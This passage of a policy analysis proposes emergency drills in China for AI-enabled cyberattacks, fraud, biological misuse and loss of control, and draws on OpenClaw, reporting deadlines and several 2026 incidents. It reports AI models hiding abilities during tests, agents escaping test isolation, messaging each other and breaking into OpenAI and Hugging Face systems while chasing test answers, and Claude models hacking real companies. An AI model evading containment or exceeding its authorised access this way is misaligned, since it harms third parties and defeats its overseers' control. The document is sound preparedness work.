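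Chinese officials and institutes accept that AI tests are unreliable, which makes drills more important. CAICT wrote in its January 2026 report on AI safety governance that testing was getting harder and that traditional management methods suited AI poorly. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said in September that China urgently needed regular professional tests for poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and tests of how strong safeguards are. Tests are also less reliable when a model hides its abilities during them.

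Testing is also partly voluntary. Public AI services that could influence opinion must register and pass a security assessment before launch. TC260's April 2025 standard for the assessment covers 31 risks in areas such as content safety, discrimination and reliability. An earlier version, from February 2024, also told developers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that copies itself, writes malicious software or helps to make biological or chemical weapons. For risks like these, China relies more on developers' own efforts. Seventeen Chinese companies promised in December 2024 to test their models before release and throughout their use. But Zhang and colleagues report that Concordia AI found only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations.

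### OpenClaw: a small real test

In early 2026 Chinese regulators had to respond to the rapid adoption of OpenClaw by technology companies and local governments across China. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that can use a computer's programs and files on its owner's behalf.

Zhang and colleagues report that in February the industry ministry warned, through its vulnerability database, that OpenClaw ran continuously, made its own decisions and could call on outside resources. The ministry said that misleading instructions, bad settings or a malicious takeover could therefore lead it to do things nobody had authorised. In March CNCERT warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand a user and delete emails or important production data. Regulators restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. The AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed trade body, told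 organisations to monitor agents for abnormal behaviour and shut them down as soon as they found a risk.

The episode shows that the warning system works, at least for a popular product with known flaws. Several official bodies spotted the danger and published specific advice, and regulators went beyond advice where they had the most authority. They did this within weeks, without a major disaster to prompt them.

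It was still an easy test. The regulators had weeks to act, whereas in a fast-moving cyberattack they might have hours. State-owned enterprises and government agencies had good reason to obey because they answer to the state. Private companies and individuals received mainly advice. Because OpenClaw is open source, nobody could withdraw copies already in use. The agent was not trying to avoid removal.

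Three bodies issued overlapping warnings. The overlap did little harm when users had time to read them all. In a faster emergency, one body might tell a hospital to change its settings while another tells it to shut the agent down.

The available accounts also leave out the figures that would best show how well the restrictions worked: how many copies each organisation had, how long it took to find and remove them, and how many it missed. Regulators could still collect such figures with a simple drill. They could hide copies of a harmless test program on a ministry's computers, including in places where staff often install software without permission, and then ask the ministry to find every copy by the end of the day.

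### Proposals to go further

Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require frontier safety policies. In such a policy, a developer names dangerous abilities its models might acquire, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and commits to testing for them. It also decides in advance how it will respond if a model reaches a given threshold, for example by tightening security or delaying release.

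The idea comes from Western AI companies, but China has its own versions. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines", which call for extra precautions, and "red lines", which can stop a model's development or release. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies registering a public AI service should also have to provide such policies and tests for catastrophic risks.

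These policies mainly serve the first two phases, prevention and early warning. The paper compares them to fire-resistant building codes and says it is less concerned with fire escapes, but it also suggests measures for the other phases. During an emergency, companies could cut off access to a dangerous model, and computing providers could deny it the machines it needs to spread. Afterwards, investigators would look for the causes without punishing people for honest mistakes.

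The proposal for drills comes in the last phase, where Zhang and colleagues recommend regular tabletop exercises. AI companies, computing providers and government agencies would talk through past incidents and near misses. These exercises would be cheap and would bring together organisations that practise separately under the TC260 guide. OpenClaw would make a good first scenario, because the participants could compare their decisions with what they did in 2026.

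But exercises based only on past incidents would have a serious weakness. Participants would already know how events had unfolded, as in Weifang's flood drill, and would not be preparing for the emergencies that most worry Zhang and colleagues, which have not happened yet. Some of the exercises should therefore use invented scenarios, and they should be held both before an emergency, as part of preparedness, and after one.

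Zhang and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Safety policies deal best with dangers that developers can foresee and measure, and they depend on companies keeping their word. Three Chinese companies, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so when the paper was written. Western companies have also backed away from commitments. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. This is one reason Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make such policies compulsory.

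Zhang and colleagues draw on disaster management and on AI companies' safety policies. Modelling AI drills on the Huwang exercise extends their argument. An exercise closer to Huwang would have real opponents and real equipment, so it could expose mistakes that people don't make in a discussion, such as switching off the wrong server. It would also be riskier, because its organisers would have to make sure that it didn't cause a real emergency.

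## What would a drill for AI misuse need to simulate?

AI misuse means people deliberately using an AI system to cause serious harm. An AI-assisted cyberattack would be the easiest kind for China's police to rehearse, because the Huwang exercise already has attackers, defenders, referees and rules. But giving the attackers an AI model and changing nothing else would leave out most of what makes such an attack hard to handle.

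### What AI changes in a cyberattack

The 16 attackers in Pudong's exercises will have little more than two person-days for each organisation. Criminals with AI agents don't have to ration their time like that. *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a single criminal whose agents attacked more than 100 companies. *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (Beinsure, 2026), which appears to describe the same campaign, reports that it covered more than 1,200 websites and that some of the successful break-ins cost about $50 each. If each company had one website, roughly one attack in twelve succeeded. That would be a poor rate for a Huwang team, but a criminal can afford to fail often at those prices.

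With so many victims at once, there would be too few people to help them. Suppose 100 companies need an emergency team on the same morning, a province has ten teams, and each company takes a team one day. The last ten companies won't get help until the tenth day. Somebody has to decide who goes first, perhaps putting a water company ahead of a furniture shop, and justify that decision to the companies that wait. Huwang's organisers can send their own response staff to a defender in trouble, but they rarely have to choose between defenders because the attacks in the exercise are harmless.

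The attacks are also faster. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a financially motivated attacker who used several agents working together. An exercise that runs only during office hours could miss an attack like that entirely.

AI will make it harder for police to guess who is responsible for an attack. They could once assume that a sophisticated attack came from a skilled group, possibly working for a state. AI Safety in China reports that in CAICT's 2025 tests of coding models, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real harm without changes. Some drills should therefore make the culprit a teenager and include early clues that point to a foreign intelligence service.

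Scenarios will need frequent revision. The same newsletter describes PACEbench, a late-2025 test by Chinese researchers in which none of seven leading models got past real defences such as a web application firewall. A drill designed around that result would have been badly out of date by October 2026.

Using real AI agents as the attackers would make a drill more realistic, but it would need a stronger boundary than Huwang has. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real organisations in three incidents during its own tests. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic reveals Claude AI model hacked three companies during tests*, the cause was a networking error that left an outside company's test range connected to the internet. The models carried on as though they were still inside the exercise. Huwang's stop order works because it goes to a few named people. With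 agents, organisers would need to be able to cut the network connection themselves, and they should check before the drill starts that the agents can't reach any outside address.

### Who holds the evidence, and what they can switch off

Huwang's organisers record the attackers' screens so they can reconstruct the attacks afterwards. Victims of a real attack see much less, perhaps only a strange login from a rented server. If the attackers are using a hosted AI service, its provider may hold the best evidence: the account and payment details, the attackers' instructions, what the AI agents did, and a list of the other targets.

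Anthropic's response to a spying campaign it detected in 2025 shows how a provider uses such evidence. The campaign used Anthropic's coding tool against technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that there were about 30 targets and that Anthropic attributed the campaign to hackers backed by the Chinese state. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them, notifying victims and coordinating with the authorities. That may be reasonable for a slow-moving spying operation, but it would take far too long against agents that steal thousands of passwords in an evening.

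A drill should make the provider choose what to switch off before it has the full picture. Its main options are these:

| Response | What it stops | What it leaves | Who else suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the suspicious accounts | Those accounts' use of the service | Stolen passwords, hidden access, new accounts | Any innocent customer among them |
| Restrict a function, such as running code | Similar attacks from any account | Attacks that don't need the function | Customers who use it for ordinary work |
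| Withdraw the model | All use of the provider's own service | Access already gained, and other companies' models | Everyone who depends on it, including some defenders |

The provider has to decide when to suspend the attackers' accounts. Suspension alerts the attackers that someone has noticed them, and they may move to another service where the provider can't watch them. Police may also ask for a delay so they can identify the person behind the account, but the next hospital on the target list remains exposed in the meantime. The drill should include a police officer who asks for two more hours and a hospital manager who has not yet been warned, so that the provider has to weigh the investigation against the risk to the hospital.

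Withdrawing a model would seldom be justified to stop 40 criminal accounts among millions of customers. It becomes more reasonable if attackers can keep opening accounts faster than the provider closes them. The provider should already know which customers, such as a hospital's message-sorting service, need a warning before it withdraws the model.

Chinese organisers should also run a version with a foreign provider. If attackers use an American model against a Chinese gas company, Chinese police can't just order the provider to hand over its records. In April 2026 a group of scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao called for governments to share signs of AI-enabled attacks across borders. They gave the United States and China a particular responsibility in their statement, published in 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). A drill would quickly show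 whether police in either country know whom to contact.

### China's reporting deadlines

China's incident-reporting rules took effect on 1 November 2025 and give drill organisers a ready-made clock. An official of the internet regulator, the CAC, set out the deadlines in Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025):

| Who has the incident | First report | Next report, for the top two severity levels | Longest wait before national authorities know |
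|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical information infrastructure | Within 1 hour, to the department protecting its sector and the police | Within half an hour, from that department to the CAC and the MPS | 1.5 hours |
| Central Party or government body | Within 2 hours, to its own cyberspace office | Within 1 hour, to the CAC | 3 hours |
| Any other network operator | Within 4 hours, to the provincial cyberspace office | Within 1 hour, to the CAC | 5 hours |

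The half-hour deadline applies to the sector's protection department, so the gas company has to meet only the first deadline. Any operator that suspects a crime must also tell the police promptly.

These limits are demanding, but the clock starts only when the operator detects the incident. Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a law firm's guide, adds that incidents at the lowest of the four severity levels need not be reported. An incident at an ordinary company reaches the second-lowest level if, for example, it causes more than 5 million yuan in direct losses, leaks the personal information of more than a million people, or disrupts essential services for more than 100,000.

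Those thresholds fit one large accident better than many small attacks. If agents stole 300,000 yuan from each of 100 companies, the total would be 30 million yuan, six times the threshold, yet no single company would have lost enough to have to report on that ground. The authorities might learn of the campaign only from a bank or a newspaper. A drill could include such losses to see who first notices that they are connected.

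The AI provider may have no deadline for reporting an attack. The rules cover incidents that harm an operator's own networks, data or services, and a provider suffers no such harm when its customer attacks somebody else. Read literally, the rules would not require a provider with a list of 60 targets to report it to anyone. Regulators could fix this by setting a reporting deadline for providers that find evidence of an attack in progress.

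An operator can send its first report before it understands the attack. It must identify the organisation and the affected systems, and describe the incident's time, type, severity and effects, as well as what it has done so far. It can report causes and clues about the attacker later, promptly according to Zhong Lun, or within 24 hours according to CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*. Neither source's list of required contents mentions AI, so an operator could file a full report without saying that AI agents might be involved. Drill organisers could add a question to the form asking whether the attacker seems to be working on many targets at once, or faster than a person could.

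### Twelve hours at Anthropic

For comparison, AI agents from Cathedral, an American security start-up, reached some of Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). They got in through ordinary third-party software for tasks such as sales and personnel, and accessed salary details, meeting records and internal messages about advanced models.

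Cathedral was testing under a programme that invites outsiders to look for weaknesses, although Anthropic says Cathedral broke some of the rules. Anthropic confirms that the agents reached a limited set of systems but says they did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the 12 hours Cathedral claims cover only the successful part of a longer attempt, and the earlier failures could have warned defenders. A drill should start its clock at the attackers' first move and include some failed attempts for defenders to notice.

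China's reporting deadlines look fast enough for a 12-hour attack, provided that someone detects it in time. An infrastructure operator would have to spot the attack within ten and a half hours of its start for the national authorities to hear about it before it ends. A central government body would have to spot it within nine hours, and an ordinary company within seven. An operator that doesn't notice the attack until the next morning can meet every deadline and still report too late to help anyone.

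Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It also disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed repairs. A Chinese drill should include that step, because managers have to decide whether to switch off the payroll system or the sales database for several days, and the security team may not have the authority to do so.

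The two companies still disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral disclosed everything it did. Both have a stake in the dispute, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic has a reputation to protect. In a drill, evaluators should keep their own complete record of the attack so they can compare it with what the defenders think happened.

### A drill clock

The following timetable combines the deadlines with an invented attack that begins at 8 p.m. The gas company, unlike the logistics company, operates critical information infrastructure.

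| Time | What happens | Deadline or decision |
|---|---|---|
| 20:00 | Agents attack 60 organisations through a maintenance program they all use | Nobody has noticed yet |
| 22:30 | A contractor sees odd logins at the gas company | It must decide whether to wake its customer |
| 23:00 | The gas company confirms an intrusion | The one-hour clock starts |
| 00:00 | Gas is still flowing | Last moment to tell the sector's protection department and the police |
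| 00:30 | The protection department has a half-complete report | Last moment to tell the CAC and the MPS, if the incident is at one of the top two levels |
| 01:00 | The AI provider finds 40 accounts behaving alike | Whom to call, and whether to suspend them |
| 02:00 | The logistics company discovers a large leak of customer data | The four-hour clock starts |
| 06:00 | The provincial cyberspace office changes shift | Last moment for the logistics company's report |
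| 07:00 | The two reports are with different officials | Last moment for the province to tell the CAC, if the incident is at one of the top two levels |
| 08:00 | Twelve hours have passed | Evaluators count how many of the 60 have received a warning |

The hardest moment probably comes around midnight, when the gas company's night staff must decide how severe the incident is, although the company has lost no money and its customers still have gas. If they grade it by the damage so far, the report may not reach Beijing that night, but grading it by what an intruder could do next risks waking a minister when a contractor has only forgotten a password.

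The contractor could also cause a delay. Under the rules, operators' contracts with security and maintenance firms must require the firms to report incidents to the operator promptly, but a technician working at half past ten may never have seen the contract. The organisers should give the contractor the first clue and measure how long the clue takes to reach the gas company.

Meeting the deadlines should earn only part of the score because, as Cyber Storm IX showed, a report that nobody follows up does little for the next victim. The more useful measure is the time between the first report and the first warning that lets another organisation protect itself. If the gas company reports at 23:40 and the logistics company gets a warning at 01:30, the system has worked. A warning at noon would be too late, even if every operator had reported on time.

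### When anyone can download the model

So far, the provider has been able to switch something off. That changes with an open-weight model, whose copies the developer can't recall.

The Chinese developer Moonshot announced one such model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 and said it planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Moonshot had noticed that the model got better at breaking into software as training went on, partly because the general training data contained security material. Before the release, the company removed security-related data from two stages of training but kept ordinary coding tasks. According to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026), the company said it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

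Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot tested the effect of cutting the model's hacking skills. The model had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, within three attempts. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 per cent. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3 per cent, and DeepSeek's rival open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 per cent.

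The cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent, which will make some attacks slower or more expensive. But the released model kept about nine tenths of the ability, and an attacker who wants a little more can use DeepSeek's model. Moonshot's published comparison is still valuable because drill organisers can use it to set a realistic skill level for the attackers.

Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, for example by letting a small organisation check old software that nobody else examines. A fair drill would give the defenders the same model as the attackers and measure which side gains more. A hospital with no programmers may gain very little from it.

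If attackers run Moonshot's Kimi model on their own machines, Moonshot can't stop them by closing suspicious accounts on its own service. The drill should begin with an official ordering Moonshot to switch the model off, and Moonshot explaining why that wouldn't stop the attackers. The participants then have to protect the targets.

Moonshot's test used flaws that were already public, so the speed of patching matters a great deal. Suppose 1,000 operators use a faulty program, and the number who haven't patched it halves every 24 hours. After *t* hours, 1,000 × 2^(−*t*/24) operators are still exposed. If attackers have a working method after six hours, about 840 operators are still exposed. To bring that below 100 within six hours, the number would have to halve every 1.8 hours. Few hospitals could patch that fast safely, since they need to check that a patch doesn't break anything else.

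The operators need protection while they wait for 1,000 repairs. Cloud companies and network operators can provide it sooner by filtering out traffic that looks like the attack. The drill should let the attackers change their method an hour later, because an AI model can easily produce variations. Organisers should also send harmless traffic that resembles the attack, to count how many genuine users the filter blocks.

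A drill should simulate warning the targets, because a warning only helps if it reaches someone who can act on it. If each call takes ten minutes, 20 officials would need ten hours to call 1,200 organisations. Automatic messages are faster, but criminals can send fake ones to trick operators into installing a harmful "repair", so participants should have to check that each warning is real. Evaluators should count how many operators acted, since a delivered message may sit unread until morning.

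The evidence is also in different places. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy argues in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026) that developers can't see what people do with downloaded models, which makes it harder to trace and punish attackers. The report suggests more monitoring by cloud companies, which could work for the largest models. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, so many criminals would have to rent machines to run a model that size. Organisers could hide one such rental among a cloud company's ordinary customers and ask the company to find it. Smaller models would leave fewer traces, though, and attackers could rent their machines abroad.

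### Biological misuse: keep it on paper and on the telephone

Organisers should not hold a live-fire exercise on biological misuse, because an attacker who actually tried to obtain dangerous knowledge from a model would create some of the danger the drill was meant to reduce. Most participants also do not need technical knowledge to practise their response. A tabletop exercise can test their decisions, and a command exercise can test whether the right people answer the phone at night.

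The risk of AI-assisted biological attacks is serious enough to justify a drill. The scientists who met in April 2026 said leading AI systems already outperform experts with doctorates on some relevant laboratory questions, and that safeguards on open-weight models are fragile. They also called for more investment in detecting, containing and responding to biological attacks, which includes the work a drill would practise.

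The exercise might start at an AI company whose monitoring flags a customer's conversation. A sealed note takes the place of the conversation. It says only that a qualified expert would find the content alarming, and nobody opens anything more detailed because nothing more detailed exists. The participants then work through the handover:

1. The AI company's duty officer, who is not a biologist, has to find an expert quickly without sending the conversation to people who don't need it.
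2. The company decides whether the danger is serious enough to call the police, and preserves the account's records before suspending it.
3. Police try to identify the customer. They have to decide whether to act at once or to watch for accomplices.
4. A specialist laboratory gives the police a view on how credible the threat is, and says how sure it is.
5. Health authorities decide whether to ask hospitals to look out for unusual illness, and how much to tell them.
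6. If there is a real danger to the public, a senior official takes charge and decides what to announce.

At the fifth step, health officials want doctors to know early, because the first patients may seem to have an ordinary illness. Police worry that a message to hundreds of hospitals will leak and that the suspect will run or destroy evidence. One compromise would be to alert a few public health laboratories first, and the drill would test whether both sides could accept this within an hour.

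Some runs should end in a false alarm. The customer might be a novelist, or a researcher with permission to do the work. If every drill ends with a real plot, participants will learn to treat every alarming conversation as a real plot, and AI companies could send the police more reports than they can handle. Evaluators should record how participants treated an innocent customer as well as how quickly they acted.

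Another version should begin at a hospital. Doctors see a cluster of strange illnesses, laboratories investigate, and the police don't find out until three days later that a suspect used an AI service. They then have to learn which company holds the records and whether it has deleted them. This is closer to what would happen with an open-weight model, where there might be no company that saw anything.

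### Mass fraud and false emergency messages

According to the Tsinghua centre's report, a small criminal group can now produce thousands of personalised messages within minutes. If 5,000 people each lose 1,000 yuan to a caller who sounds like their daughter, the criminals have taken 5 million yuan, but no single victim can see the pattern. Banks and telephone companies would probably see it first. A drill could give each of them part of the evidence and measure how long they take to share it and hold the suspicious transfers.

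False emergency messages are more dangerous during a real emergency. After the March 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall, supporters of an Islamic State branch circulated a video in which an AI-generated newsreader announced the group's claim of responsibility. The same technique could produce a convincing video of an official telling a city that its water is poisoned. Drill organisers should show such a message only to a closed group on a simulated social media site, like the one in Cyber Storm, because a leaked copy could cause real panic. The city government then has to issue a correction that people believe, preferably through a channel they already trust.

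### The American tabletop exercises of 2024

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that runs Cyber Storm, has already rehearsed part of this. In June 2024 it brought more than 50 specialists from government and companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, to a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. For four hours they discussed an attack on an AI-enabled system and how they would share information about it. CISA held a second exercise that September, based on an incident in financial services, at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers.

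CISA drew on both exercises for its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025. The playbook lists what companies should include when they voluntarily report an AI-related attack or weakness, and explains what CISA does with the information. This guidance was a sensible response to the confusion in Cyber Storm IX.

The exercises mostly treated AI as the target. A drill based on the events of 2026 would also need AI agents as attackers, and participants who must act within hours. Legal protection for companies that share information about cyber threats has proved less secure than they might have hoped. Congress let the 2015 US law that provides it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before renewing it temporarily.

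凤凰网 reports that American officials are now rehearsing other AI scenarios with Cathedral. One of the company's founders previously took part in Pentagon wargames about a foreign power obtaining the research of leading American AI developers. Cathedral has contracts with three federal agencies and sells AI security tools, so it would benefit from larger exercises, as QiAnXin would in China.

### Roles, injects and measures

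A first Chinese drill could leave out the biological scenario and use only the rows about cyberattack. The numbers in the injects are examples.

| Role | Inject | What evaluators measure |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure operator and its contractor | The contractor notices a strange login late in the evening | Time from the first clue to a usable report |
| Ordinary company | A theft too small for compulsory reporting | Whether it tells anyone |
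| AI provider | 40 suspicious accounts, one of which belongs to a hospital | Time to suspend the right accounts, innocent users cut off, evidence saved |
| Open-weight developer | An official orders it to switch off every copy | Time until officials turn to protecting the targets |
| Cloud company | One customer is running a downloaded model for the attackers | Time to find the customer, and innocent customers investigated |
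| Software manufacturer | A flaw in a program used by 1,000 operators | Time to issue a repair, and the share installed after 6, 24 and 72 hours |
| Sector regulators, police and the CAC | Three reports of the same attack with three different grades | Time to agree on one grade and one person in charge |
| CNCERT, the national response team | 1,200 possible targets, and a false warning already in circulation | Share of targets that take the right action within six hours |
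| Laboratory and health authority | A sealed note about an alarming conversation | Time to an expert judgement, and how many people saw restricted information |
| Banks and telephone companies | Thousands of small, similar transfers | Time to connect the cases, and money stopped |
| City government and broadcasters | A fake official announces that the water is unsafe | Time to a correction, and how many people in the closed group believe it |

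## What would a drill for loss of control need to simulate?

Loss of control can begin while everyone involved is doing their normal work, so there may be no culprit for the police to look for, as there always is in a misuse drill. The people it harms may not know that an AI system is responsible, and the developer may be the only one who can tell them.

### An intrusion with no intruder

The best guide to such an event is an incident at the American developer OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when it was testing how well several of its models could break into software. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models got round the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told the models to do this,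 and they were mostly looking for the answers to the test.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What people understood |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and agents using the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much this mattered |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded an internal service, and OpenAI opened a security incident | An outage with some exposed passwords |
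| 8 July | OpenAI had rebuilt the service, and agents got back onto the internet the same day | The problem seemed to be over |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's working systems | OpenAI had not noticed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken in | It did not know whose agent it was |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to start stopping its tests | Something was misusing internal accounts |
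| 20–21 July | OpenAI made the connection, told Hugging Face, then told the public | The agents were OpenAI's own |

Hugging Face therefore spent several days facing an attacker it couldn't identify. According to the security company ElcomSoft, when Hugging Face announced the break-in, it didn't know which model was behind the agent or who was running it, so police called in on 16 July would have started looking for a hacker.

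Early estimates of the scale were also far too low. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), investigators from METR, an institute that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, not the one or two assumed in earlier accounts. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A drill should start with a similar underestimate and measure how long the participants take to drop it.

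The drill should open with what looks like a routine fault. At OpenAI the trouble first became hard to ignore as an outage, on a Saturday that was also a national holiday. Staff repaired the service, as competent staff normally would. If organisers open a drill by announcing that an AI system has escaped, they remove the hardest part, which is recognising that an overloaded server is a sign of a larger problem.

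China's reporting deadlines start when an incident is detected, and OpenAI could have given late May, 5 July or 19 July as its detection date. A Chinese company in the same position could honestly choose the last date and meet its deadline. Evaluators should measure reporting time from the earliest clue that anyone in the company saw, even if that person told nobody.

The response was also split between companies. OpenAI stopped its test runs and locked away the parameters of the model mainly responsible, but it could not search Hugging Face's servers for anything the agents had left there. Hugging Face could change its passwords but could not stop the agents. In a drill, the developer and the hosting company should sit in separate rooms with separate evidence, and neither should know at first that the other has a problem. For an open-weight model, the developer's half of the response would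 be missing.

### Detection, escalation and containment

Researchers at RAND, an American research institution, had described many of these weaknesses a year earlier in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). They found that governments and developers had no shared list of warning signs and did not agree on which abilities would make loss of control possible. Detection depended on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few outside checks, and a model might behave differently in tests than in use.

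Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response, and each company's safety framework handled the question differently. A threshold might have helped at OpenAI, where a team noticed the unauthorised activity about six weeks before the July outage. Staff could easily have followed a rule to report any unapproved internet access by a test model to the head of security the same day.

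They judged firewalls and similar security tools essential for containment but possibly insufficient, especially if an AI system gains control of many resources before anyone notices. The OpenAI case supports both points. An ordinary security alert about internal accounts exposed the agents, but only eight days after they had started breaking into Hugging Face's production systems.

Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly. They also want governments to consider compulsory reporting and to give developers' employees a protected way to raise concerns. A drill could test that protected channel with a scripted message in which an engineer tells the regulator that the company's model behaved strangely three weeks ago and that a manager dismissed the incident. The regulator would have to decide whether to call the company that night,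 and the company would have to respond without trying to identify the engineer.

Researchers have begun work on warning signs, and three Americans presented some of it in talks on loss of control at forums in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes what they presented, including a method from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The method adapts the way intelligence agencies watch for early indications of a crisis. Whether it works for AI is unknown, but a drill would be an inexpensive way to test it. Organisers could give the list of indicators to one group of participants but not to another, then compare how soon each group raises the alarm.

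### Matching the response to the event

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers how drastic the response should be after an incident is detected. This depends partly on whether the incident is accidental or adversarial.

An accidental loss of control comes from speed or from many systems reacting to one another, as when trading programs drive a market down within minutes. No AI system is trying to defeat its operators. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs that operators install beforehand and can quickly reset. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading, and nuclear plants use them to shut down a reactor.

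In an adversarial event, an AI system works against attempts to stop it. Gruetzemacher recommends that officials respond by escalating one step at a time, with each step harsher than the last and requiring approval at a higher level. They would keep each step in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

Both kinds of response come in three classes of severity. The last column of the table is this reference's own judgement.

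| Class | Accidental event | Adversarial event | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no serious restriction of infrastructure | Automatic off switches, isolated test systems, human approval at set points | Closer monitoring, isolating chosen systems, AI tools that counter the rogue system | Companies have isolated and stopped systems in real incidents; the counter-AI is only a proposal |
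| 1: serious restrictions | Emergency shutdown orders, splitting up national networks, emergency limits on computing | Cutting networks, denying computing power, a coordinated international response | No known use against an AI system |
| 2: widespread shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separating infrastructure across borders | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic damage | No, and nobody could safely practise it for real |

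Class 0 covers anything up to the disruption of a single data centre. Gruetzemacher expects few incidents to fall just above that level, because an AI system that has spread to a second data centre has probably spread to many. If so, the next option for a company that has practised only with its own off switch could be a request to the government, which it has never made before.

The OpenAI incident looks adversarial because the agents got round controls, but it also looks accidental because their cooperation grew out of test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. OpenAI's response on 5 July resembled a circuit breaker. It closed a known weakness, rebuilt the service and resumed testing, but the agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat returns everyone to the starting point. He also accepts that the two kinds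 of event can overlap, and leaves open how responders should tell them apart. Until that is settled, a sensible default is to treat an unclear case as adversarial, because it is easier to recover from keeping a service off for an extra day than from letting a threat back in.

Somani and colleagues define loss of control broadly, as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous AI system and the consequences could be catastrophic. Gruetzemacher counts only cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, which might exclude the OpenAI incident. The broader definition suits drills better because nobody can know at the start of an incident how hard it will be to regain control.

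The two works agree on most practical points. Both recommend that responders prepare containment before a crisis and match the response to the danger. They also argue that one country or company can't manage a widely distributed system alone, although Gruetzemacher leaves international coordination to later work.

Neither gives a threshold for triggering a response. A stock exchange can halt trading when an index falls by a set percentage, and a reactor can shut down when an instrument passes a set reading, but no instrument measures loss of control. Companies can measure rough substitutes, such as how many agents are running, how much data is leaving the network, or how often a test system contacts an outside address. Before a drill, a company could apply a proposed limit to a month of its own records and count how often normal work would have exceeded it. If that would have happened 40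 times, engineers will soon switch the breaker off.

### What the crisis games found

The Institute for Security and Technology simulated a loss-of-control crisis in Washington on 8 April 2025. Participants played American agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors, including China. They first received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. They then saw signs of foreign interference and weak infrastructure, followed by a hint that China might have built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

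The teams had to decide how far to trust the intelligence, what response would be proportionate and how to contain the system. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), one participant, Peter Huang, concluded that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events and doubted that any single plan could cover them all. The institute itself concluded that existing crisis procedures may be too slow for AI and too dependent on clear information. It did not publish the teams' decisions, so planners elsewhere can reuse the scenario but can't learn which choices the teams found hardest.

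*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, a two-hour tabletop exercise that RAND held over two months, starting in spring 2025. Participants played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security.

In the first half, a cyberattack of unknown origin hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. In the second half, set a week later, the officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out. The agents are spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories, and nobody knows what they are trying to achieve.

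The participants' decisions depended above all on whom they blamed:

- If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China.
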